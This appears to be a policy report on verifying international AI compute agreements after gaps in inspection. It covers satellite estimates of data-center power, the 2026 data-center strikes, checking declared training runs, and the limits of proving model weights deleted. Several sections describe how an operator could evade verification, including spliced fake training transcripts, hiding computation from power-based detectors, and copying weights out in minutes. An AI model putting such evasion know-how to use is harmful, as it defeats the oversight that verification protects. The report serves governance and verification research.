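Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to identify a data center in satellite images by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images are frequent enough to show when contractors clear the land and finish the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes much sharper images, with pixels covering 30 cm or less across. Drones with thermal cameras can help show when a site started running, but they need access to the airspace.

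Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so cooling equipment indicates how much power a data center can use. Epoch AI multiplies the number of cooling units by the capacity it expects of each one, then divides by an allowance for heat from other sources. In the United States, it can compare the result with local air-quality permits. Diesel generators pollute, so owners normally need a permit that lists theirs. A government that had expelled inspectors could also stop publishing such permits.

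Only people with access can confirm what types of chip a data center contains, how many racks are full and how heavily the chips are used. Outsiders often cannot tell who is using them, because contracts for renting computing power are usually secret. Some buildings also show little of their capacity from outside. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious external cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

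Small sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That limit comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of many other buildings. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container and needs no noticeable cooling outside. Koopmanschap and Barten think that an actively hidden facility with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

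### How good the public estimates are

Epoch AI's list covered 96 sites in early December 2026, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15%, from earlier in the year, was based on older data. Most of the sites are in the United States, so the list would be less useful for checking a Chinese declaration.

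For sites on the list, Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling method could be off by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, its results were between 77% and 118% of that reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the method using the same reference data, so the error at an unfamiliar site could be larger.

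Combining sources helps in estimating capacity. For Stargate Abilene, six estimates of the total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

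There are few other estimates to compare with these. The consultancy SemiAnalysis also tracks data centers by satellite, but it sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### From megawatts to chips

Suppose inspectors know that a site can draw 100 MW in total. The number of chips it can run is

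chips = total power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and cooling

The site can run about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kW, or 50,000 if each needs 2 kW. Until someone identifies the chip type, an estimate based on the site's power supply is uncertain by about 21,000 chips.

Even knowing the chip type does not give an exact chip count, because buildings differ in how much electricity they use for cooling. By default, Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for other owners. If the 1.4 kW figure is for a chip in the first kind of building, the same chip would need about 1.63 kW in the second kind, and the 100 MW site could run only 61,000 of them.

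The uncertainty is greater when the power figure comes from satellite images. If the true value could be between 71 and 140 MW, the site could run as few as 36,000 of the 2 kW chips or as many as 100,000 of the 1.4 kW chips. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. This method works less well if the owner buys smuggled chips or keeps old ones in service.

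A meter measures the electricity a site is using, which may be well below what it can use. If the 100 MW site is drawing 60 MW, it might have 30,000 of the 2 kW chips running at full power, or 50,000 with many of them idle. It could also have thousands more in storage. The capacity of the supply limits how many chips can run at once, but inspectors have to go inside to count all the chips on site.

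The calculation also assumes that nearly all the power goes to AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the power of a Kaluga site owned by the Russian internet company Yandex at 63 MW. Dividing by 1.4 kW per chip gives 45,000 chips, but the true number would be far lower if ordinary servers used much of the electricity. Two of the Yandex sites hit in October 2026 ran both AI and everyday cloud services, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

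### Changes a returning inspector could date

In a hypothetical example of how a gap affects these estimates, inspectors leave a 100 MW site that holds 50,000 chips needing 2 kW each. They return after twelve months to find a second hall, a 150 MW supply and 75,000 chips of the same type.

Inspectors can date construction more easily than any other change. Archived satellite images show that contractors installed the second hall's cooling units in the fifth month, so the 25,000 additional chips are very unlikely to have run there before then. They might have run for seven months or only since the day before the inspectors came back. The second hall could therefore have added up to 175,000 chip-months (25,000 × 7) to the original hall's maximum of 600,000 (50,000 × 12).

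Serial numbers could narrow this down. If the manufacturer's records show that the additional chips left the factory in the ninth month, the chips can have run for three months at most. Monthly electricity bills might show when the site's power use rose. Inspectors would want the bills from a utility that neither the site's owner nor its government could influence, but there may be no such utility.

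Chip replacement inside an existing building is harder to date. If the owner swapped the original 50,000 chips for newer ones that needed the same power, neither the images nor the electricity bills would reveal it. The inspectors would find unfamiliar serial numbers and could learn from the manufacturer when it had shipped the chips, but they would depend on the operator's logs to learn when the chips went into service.

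The final count may not reveal temporary moves. Suppose 10,000 chips spent six months in other buildings and then returned to their racks. The site's maximum power use would have been 20 MW lower in those months, but ordinary idle time and maintenance can leave that much of a 100 MW supply unused. If the owner had spread the chips evenly over ten buildings, satellite images would probably not have revealed them. Shipping records or staff interviews might be the only evidence.

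### The attacks of 2026

The first of the year's major attacks on data centers came in March, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, a loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Ukraine struck five Russian sites within eleven days. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) gives the dates:

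| Date | Place | Owner or user |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank |
| 18 October | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network |

Russia continued its recent attacks on data centers in Ukraine. On 19 October, a Russian missile destroyed the equipment at a site owned by the telecommunications company Datagroup, which said it could not restore operations (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

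The Yandex strikes matter most for AI accounts because the three sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, noted on 14 October that Yandex had not said whether the supercomputers were damaged. A day later, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that outside specialists thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three seriously. The sites cooled their electronics with outside air, which could have carried soot into the machines. Cleaning them could take months, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years.

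On 26 October, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was deploying them at "new computing sites". They were apparently still offline, since the statement in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) refers to what they would do "once brought back online". Neither account is strong evidence, because Yandex had a commercial reason to reassure its customers and the specialists had reasoned from the fires and the design of the buildings. Only an examination of the machines could show whether they were damaged.

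Sberbank's data center was still under construction when it was struck, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026), and the supercomputer planned for it was not due to start until 2027. The bank said its services were running normally, and some commentators inferred that its sites were better protected than Yandex's, but the data center may have had few working machines to lose. Satellites detected fires there, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026), but a heat signal does not show whether AI chips were burning.

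### Destroyed, damaged, salvaged or moved

After an attack, inspectors would have to decide what had happened to each chip. Suppose a strike hits the invented site while it still has 50,000 chips. The operator reports that 20,000 were destroyed and 10,000 damaged. Technicians salvaged another 5,000 from broken servers and installed them in new ones, and the remaining 15,000 were intact and went to other sites.

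Inspectors can check the intact chips by serial number if the operator takes them to the new sites. They can also check the salvaged chips this way if the chip register lists each chip separately. If it lists only servers, the 5,000 salvaged chips will be in machines that are not on the register.

Damaged chips can return to service. If inspectors remove 10,000 damaged chips from the register and the operator later repairs half of them, 5,000 working chips will be missing from the register. It would be safer to keep every damaged chip on the register until someone has seen it destroyed.

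Destroyed chips leave the most doubt. If inspectors find readable serial numbers on the remains of only 14,000 out of 20,000 chips, the other 6,000 could have been destroyed too or could be running somewhere else. At 2 kW each, those 6,000 would need 12 MW. Satellites might find them in a single building, but probably not if they were split among six buildings using 2 MW each.

A power check would not help, because a bombed site may draw no electricity whether it contains all of its chips or none.

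### Losing the baseline as well

A strike can destroy both the chips and the evidence needed for this sorting. The security cameras that Scher and Thiergart would use to keep a chip count current would be in the building under attack, along with any seals and meters. If the only copy of the chip register or the operating logs was also there, inspectors would have no baseline when they returned.

The AWS attacks show that this kind of loss can be permanent. In September 2026, six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what the system's backups were designed to withstand. *AWS ‘Unable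 To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had been able to resume work elsewhere from backups or from data that was still accessible. A register copied to another country would also survive a strike, but it would still describe the chips as they were before the attack.

Replacements make the accounts harder to rebuild. AWS can buy new equipment openly, so manufacturers will have a record of it. Russia buys advanced chips through intermediaries because of Western sanctions, so manufacturers may not list them as sales to Russia. An expert told Reuters that sanctions could also make Yandex's chips slow to replace. If some old chips survived, inspectors would have to tell them apart from replacements with no clear history.

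The owner may also be less willing to cooperate. Large data centers are easy to find and impossible to move, but chips that have left a bombed site are much harder to locate. Like Iran with its uranium after the 2025 strikes, the owner might fear that telling inspectors where the chips are would invite another attack.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centers could be a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that major powers can deter one another from seeking a decisive advantage through AI by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Rivals could disable a project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured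 AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favor clear rules on escalation, data centers built far from cities, and more transparency about those centers. A state that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to attack based on a guess. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that states can see enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, because an important advance in algorithms might not change either. A state could therefore overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

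The 2026 attacks tested at most part of the proposal, because neither Ukraine nor Iran was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Ukraine was retaliating for strikes on its own data centers, and Iran said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the U.S. military. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the Yandex strikes to have little effect on the global AI race, since Russia was already years behind.

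The attacks support the claim that data centers are easy to disable. A drone with a fairly light load of explosives can cause lasting damage, and Yandex lost the use of three major sites in four days. The attacks give less support to the idea that an attacker can tell whether sabotage has worked. A state that bombed a data center to stop an AI project would need to know whether the chips had survived. Eighteen days after the first Yandex strike, the only public evidence about this was one statement from the company. An attacker with no better information might strike again to be sure, or wrongly assume that the project was over.

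Transparency carries a risk here too, because a rival could use a register of how many chips are at each site to choose targets. In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that data centers in the Gulf would be targets if fighting resumed. Owners there would have good reason to want any register kept confidential, but a rival state can be reassured only by information it is allowed to see.

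## Training runs and model weights that no one observed

Even complete records of chips and electricity would not show what the chips had computed. A training run, the computation that produces a model's weights, leaves no mark on the hardware. North Korea's reactor fuel, by contrast, carried physical traces of its history until workers mixed the rods in 1994.

The product of a training run is also harder to account for than uranium or missiles because it is a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original unchanged, so comparing opening and closing stock would not reveal the copy.

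After a gap, inspectors can at least calculate a maximum: the most computation that the known chips could have done.

### The largest run that would fit in the gap

The calculation needs only the number of chips, their speed and the length of the gap:

computation = chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Suppose inspectors are away for 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds, from a site with 50,000 chips that each do 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The maximum is

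50,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 15,552,000 ≈ 3×10²⁶ FLOP

California's SB 53, which has regulated frontier AI developers since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A now-revoked U.S. executive order used the same threshold to decide which models companies had to report (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). The hypothetical site could have performed three times that many operations, and would have reached the threshold in 58 days.

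Stricter limits leave inspectors even less time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 50,000 chips could reach in 14 hours. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. In the 180-day maximum, the same chips could complete about 60 runs the size of gpt-oss-120B's.

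The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. This percentage, called utilization, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how the 180-day maximum changes. The middle row uses the 26,000 chips still in doubt after the invented twelve-month gap in a chip register.

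| Chips | 20% utilization | 40% utilization | 90% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3×10²⁵ | 6×10²⁵ | 1.4×10²⁶ |
| 26,000 | 8×10²⁵ | 1.6×10²⁶ | 3.6×10²⁶ |
| 50,000 | 1.6×10²⁶ | 3.1×10²⁶ | 7×10²⁶ |

Returning inspectors cannot measure past utilization, so a cautious inspector would use the last column. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly double the figures again.

Inspectors can lower the maximum by verifying that the chips were used for other work. To rule out a run above 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, they would need to show that permitted work took up at least 68% of the site's computation. Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting.

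Even a firm maximum is weak evidence of what the resulting model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. They can also start from an existing model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public. A run far below the maximum could therefore produce a better model than an older run above it, and a run close to the maximum could fail.

### Checking a run that the developer declares

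If a developer declares a run, inspectors can ask for its training transcript, a record of the data, code and settings, and snapshots of the weights saved during training. The inspectors pick two consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training between them and see whether they get the same result. This tests whether the declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete.

The compute needed depends on how much of the training they repeat. Suppose the developer used the full 3×10²⁶ FLOP on one run and saved 1,000 snapshots. Repeating ten of the segments would take about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, or 90 days on 1,000 chips. If 1% of the segments were false, ten checks would have only about a 10% chance of including a false one. The snapshots would fill at least 2 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training from each one. The chips would also have to be in a facility that both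 sides trust not to leak the weights, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Repeating a training run honestly can also give slightly different results, because chips round numbers in different ways. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addressed this problem in a small experiment. Training took 11 seconds, a full audit took 13.5 seconds, and the records took up 18 MB. Because a full audit takes about as long as training, proposals for large models rely on samples.

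A dishonest developer could try to fake a transcript. Baker and colleagues describe an attack that joins segments from different runs, so only the joins are false and inspectors checking a random sample would probably miss them. Another attack uses "training" code that loads finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors can require random starting weights and a random data order, and test whether each snapshot has memorized the data most recently used to train it. Researchers have tested these defenses only to a limited extent. Requiring a random data order also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

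Inspectors also need to know that nobody rewrote the transcript later. Developers can make a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of replaying language-model training from logs, notes that this does not constrain a malicious operator who controls both the file and its recorded hash. The developer therefore has to give the hash to someone else when the file is made, which makes the hash a commitment.

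In the method described in *SciCheck* (2026), the developer hashes the snapshots after each pass through the data and records the result on a shared ledger. The verifier then chooses segments using random numbers generated after that result was recorded, so the developer cannot know in advance which segments have to be genuine.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a commitment at every training step and repeats about 1% of the steps. If each step has a 1% chance of selection, the repetitions alone would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who inserted 300 false steps. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main tests, on two processors, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

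That overhead is modest, but the largest test model had 1/500 as many weights as the trillion-weight example. To keep the method fast, Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer cannot forge or alter an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machines. That may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, one use they propose, but it is a weak assumption about a government.

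### Proofs that need no repetition

Cryptographers have a stronger method, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a developer can prove each training step separately and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

The obstacle is the computation needed to prove each training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one step on a small image-recognition network. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The paper describes proving every step for a large language model as impractical with current techniques, and *OVIG* (2026) likewise calls such proofs resource-intensive and difficult to deploy at scale.

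Their own method proves how well a finished model performs on a test, which is easier. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how well the model performs on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main parts of the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model or how much computation training took.

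Special hardware might eventually provide a similar record more cheaply. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing secure processors beside AI chips to issue receipts for the data they process. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to retrofit to existing chips in under two years, but they expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

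### Looking for a run that nobody declared

A perfect transcript of one training run does not rule out a second run on the same chips. To look for a second run, inspectors need measurements that cover everything the chips do. Electricity use is one candidate, since every operation consumes some.

The results depend heavily on the question inspectors ask. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) asked whether a chip was doing anything other than its declared work. He clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector that had learned only patterns of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, even when he used five methods to disguise it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false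 alarm in 8.8 hours.

This is a strong result for one chip and a very small model, although Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The result also depends on a trustworthy baseline. In one experiment, he added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every interval of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. An operator could corrupt the baseline in this way if inspectors made their first recordings after a gap in monitoring.

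Kimpson and colleagues tested how well power readings could rule out hidden computation, with much less encouraging results. The energy needed for one operation varies with the numbers involved, their precision and the chip's voltage, so an operator can run the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for something else. In the worst case, power readings from Nvidia A100 chips could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. With the most extensive additional checks, that figure fell to 5.9%.

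Over 180 days, 5.9% of the theoretical capacity of 50,000 H100s would be about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. That is below California's threshold but around nine times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. The comparison is rough because the measurements came from a different chip and the method assumes the worst case. Power use alone also does not show what kind of work the chips are doing, since climate simulations or financial models can look like AI training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

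Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that record hashes of all the traffic between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the original data. With 3,200 random checks, they would have a 96% chance of noticing if 0.1% of the records were false. The system is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The devices would not stop a secret training run, but they would make it harder to send the results out unnoticed, provided that guards also prevented anyone from carrying a drive out of the site.

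A physical restriction could make the records less important. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with outside connections just fast enough to deliver text answers. Training across several groups would then be very slow. One group, at the speed assumed above, could do about 8×10²³ FLOP in 180 days. If inspectors had sealed the connections and found the seals intact, they would have some evidence that no larger training run had taken place in their absence. That evidence would weaken as developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

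### Starting after the gap

Most of these methods depend on something that people recorded or installed while the chips were running.

| Method | What must survive from the gap | What inspectors could learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and partial repetition | Snapshots, data and code | Whether a declared run is consistent, but not whether there were others |
| Commitments | Hashes that someone outside the developer's control received at the time | Whether anyone changed the records after that date |
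| Proof of every training step | The developer's full record of the run | In principle, how the weights came about, at a prohibitive cost |
| Proof of a model's performance | The weights | What that model can do |
| Power readings | Meter data that the operator could not alter | A rough limit on hidden computation |
| Network hashes | Both the hashes and the original traffic | Whether declared traffic is genuine |

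While inspectors are away, an honest developer could still publish a daily hash of its model weights without anyone entering the building. When access resumed, inspectors would know that the saved snapshots dated from the gap and could repeat parts of the training to check them. But a developer could also have left a second run out of the published record.

If the developer did not deposit any hashes, it can still give inspectors snapshots to test. But it may have made those snapshots after the gap, perhaps by training a harmless model to explain what the chips had been doing. Doing this for a large run would take a lot of compute, though a government with thousands of spare chips would have enough.

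### When there are no records

People who worked on a training run remember it even if no one kept the logs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) proposes that inspectors visit AI developers to interview staff and audit documents. Interviews need no new technology and can begin as soon as access resumes. Interviewing staff separately might expose contradictions about which project used the chips in a particular month, but interviews are unlikely to establish how many operations a run took unless someone kept notes.

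Inspectors can also test any model the developer discloses. If it answers questions about an event in August, at least some of its training probably took place after that event, though this might have been only a small update. Strong performance would show that the developer had access to a good model, but not how large the original training run was. The developer could also hand over a weaker model and keep a better one.

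Suppliers may have records that the developer cannot change. A foreign cloud company would know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Utilities, banks and companies that sell training data might have useful invoices. These records could lower the maximum estimate or identify months that need an explanation, but a bill for 10 million chip-hours usually does not show what the customer computed. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined developer could hide purchases behind shell companies. A state that trains models in its own data centers would leave fewer of these records abroad.

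### Why nobody can prove that the last copy is gone

If inspectors found a banned model and the government agreed to delete it, they could watch technicians wipe every known machine. A device can also prove remotely that it has overwritten its memory, for example by receiving enough random data to fill that memory and then sending the data back. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes three protocols of this general type that work even if the device has outside help, as long as communication with the helper is slow.

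But such a proof covers only one device. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that nobody can detect the copying of ordinary digital information, so whoever has the information cannot prove that there is no secret backup. Better inspection of the known machines would not help, because a backup could be on a machine that inspectors do not know about.

Quantum physics allows an exception. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, showed that someone who receives quantum-encrypted data can prove, before getting the key, that they deleted it. This is of little use for model weights, because the developer has already had them in readable form for its chips to use during training.

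Modifying a model raises the same difficulty. *ZK-APEX* (2025) offers a way to prove that someone has correctly removed the influence of particular data from a model, but it does not address whether a copy of the old weights remains. A developer could therefore remove a dangerous ability in front of inspectors and still have the earlier version on a drive.

Even a very short gap in monitoring can matter for model weights. Cankaya and colleagues describe a 100-gigabit-per-second connection as typical at the edge of a data center. At full speed, it could carry a 2-terabyte file out in 160 seconds. Inspectors who return after an hour might be able to rule out that a large training run took place while they were away, but not that someone copied an existing model.

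The recipient would still need chips to run the model. About 30 H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, could hold a 2-terabyte model with some room to spare. That is far too few for satellites to detect, and they would fit in an ordinary server room.

### Could hundreds of people keep a run secret?

A reasonable objection to this pessimism is that a very large training run is hard to hide because it takes a large organization. Published contributor lists compiled by Baker and colleagues name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice something, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. A run on 50,000 chips would also use around 70 MW, well within what satellites can detect.

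The more people know about a banned run, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people reveals it is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. With 20 people it is 18%. If a government frightens its staff enough to cut the individual chance to 0.1%, the figure for 287 people falls to 25%. Fear or loyalty would probably affect everyone at once, so their choices would not be independent and the true chance could be lower still.

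The people who know about a training run may also be far fewer than those who contribute to it. A lawful model needs product designers, safety testers and many researchers who try out ideas, but a team repeating a known method on an existing cluster might need few of them. The technicians who maintain the chips might not know what was running. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that violators could rely on a small, carefully vetted group, and that AI systems may take over more of the engineering.

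The physical traces are most informative when the site itself is secret. At a declared data center, 70 MW of power demand is normal, and satellites would detect the same heat whether the chips were serving customers or training a banned model.

South Africa's experience supports both sides. The size of its uranium stock made inspectors suspect a weapons program before the government admitted to one, but the officials who showed them the shed at Vastrap in 1992 did not explain what it was for.

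Large secret runs would carry a real risk of exposure, especially if employees already had safe ways to contact inspectors before the gap began. A whistleblower could tell inspectors that a run had taken place and where to look, but might not know whether anyone had copied the weights, because one person with access can do that alone.

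## How long the uncertainty lasts and what reduces it

Some monitoring gaps stop mattering within months of the inspectors' return, and others are still unresolved decades later. The table shows the status of the five nuclear and arms-control cases in December 2026.

| Case | Lost knowledge | Can inspectors remeasure it? | Surviving records | Cooperation | Length of gap | Usable baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
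| North Korea, plutonium | How much the reactor had made by 1992 | Not since workers mixed the fuel rods in 1994, though graphite and waste might help | Operator's logs, never tested against samples | Partial, without the key samples | 6 years, then further breaks | None after 34 years |
| South Africa, HEU | Output of the pilot plant | HEU yes, depleted uranium only roughly | Detailed plant logs | Broad | Almost 14 years | 22 months for the HEU, until 2010 for the whole country |
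| Iran, centrifuges | Number made since February 2021 | Only the machines they can find | Incomplete recordings, held by Iran | Ended in stages | Almost 6 years | None, and the IAEA says it cannot restore the record |
| Iran, uranium | Amount and location | Yes, if the containers are intact | The inspectors' own inventory | None at the bombed sites | Almost 18 months | None yet; weeks at best, years if much has spilled |
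| Russia, warheads | Number deployed | The present number, but not past ones | Declarations up to September 2022 | Ended in February 2023 | Over 6 years without inspections | None now; about two months after the 14-month gap of 2009–2011 |

The length of a gap in monitoring is a poor guide to how long the doubt lasts. South Africa's enrichment plant went without inspections for more than twice as long as North Korea's reactor, but the IAEA reached a judgment on it in under two years. South Africa had a closed plant, old logs and a government that wanted inspectors to believe it. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of such factors, but the differences between the cases suggest what to look for.

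### Why some gaps stay open

Uncertainty about missing nuclear material barely shrinks with time, because the material decays so slowly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so if North Korea hid 5 kg in 1989, only about 5 grams of it have decayed since. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Uncertainty about centrifuges and AI chips shrinks faster because they break down, and chips also fall behind newer ones. Model weights do not wear out, and anyone who has them can make fresh copies.

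Production during the gap adds to the amount in doubt, as it did in Iran's centrifuge workshops, whereas South Africa's closed plant could add nothing. But production can also make an old doubt less important. North Korea's later plutonium production made the amount in doubt from 1989 a small part of the total, though it did not show what had happened that year.

Inspectors can learn only what physical traces and old records reveal, and how much of that they learn depends on cooperation. South Africa let inspectors use its logs, but North Korea has not let them sample its reactor graphite, which may still hold evidence. A missile that carried two extra warheads last year, or a chip that took part in a banned training run, may bear no physical trace of it.

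How long the uncertainty lasts also depends on the rule that inspectors are enforcing. New START limited the weapons each country had at any given time, so a new count could settle whether a country was complying. In North Korea, inspectors needed to know how much plutonium the country had ever made, which they could not learn from a new count. A cap on the number of AI chips would be more like New START, and a ban on certain training runs more like the North Korean case. Negotiators who expect interruptions in monitoring therefore have a reason to prefer limits on current stocks, even if they worry more about past training runs.

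### A model of a hidden chip stock

Suppose a country hides 100,000 AI chips during a monitoring gap and declares another million. Inspectors return, see everything that happens from then on, and never find the hidden chips. Three yearly rates determine how much those chips still matter after *t* years:

surviving chips = 100,000 × (1 − yearly loss)^t

share of declared stock = surviving chips ÷ (1,000,000 × growth^t)

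equivalent chips = surviving chips × algorithmic gain^t

The last line expresses what the survivors can do with better algorithms as the number of chips that would have been needed to do it at the start. With a loss of 7% a year, a declared stock that doubles every year, and algorithms that need a third as much computation each year, the results after three years are

100,000 × 0.93³ ≈ 80,000 surviving chips

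80,000 ÷ 8,000,000 ≈ 1% of the declared stock, down from 10%

80,000 × 27 ≈ 2.2 million equivalent chips

The hidden stock has become less important but more capable. Those rates are illustrative round numbers, and the published estimates differ from them, in one case enormously.

### How long chips last

Epoch AI assumes that data-center chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If lifetimes are normally distributed, about 91% of new chips would still work after three years. Epoch AI chose five years as a midpoint between figures from two systems. The 18,688 Nvidia chips in the Titan supercomputer averaged one failure per chip every 2.9 years. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it had 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, or about one per chip every nine years.

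Many of these failures did not destroy the chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined two and a half years of errors on a large academic system. It found that faults in the links between chips did not always stop a job, because the hardware could detect the error and try again. Failure counts therefore overstate how many chips an owner loses for good.

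Investors and manufacturers also disagree about how long chips last. Critics of the AI industry's accounting put a chip's realistic life at two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six, according to SpaceDaily. The blogger Goedecke cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old chips running at full use. He also cites the head of AWS, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last, but servers still running after several years are good evidence against a two-year life.

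Half the hidden chips survive for three years if the average life is three years instead of five, and nearly all do if it is nine. On Epoch AI's default assumption, only about half of a batch of two-year-old chips would last another three years, so a hidden stock of second-hand chips would shrink much faster than a new one.

Owners also retire chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that newer chips do more computation per watt, so in a building with a fixed power supply, an old chip eventually earns less than its electricity and cooling cost. Epoch AI found that the last known use of recent chip designs in training one of the ten largest models came a median of 3.9 years after release (range 2.3 to 4.5).

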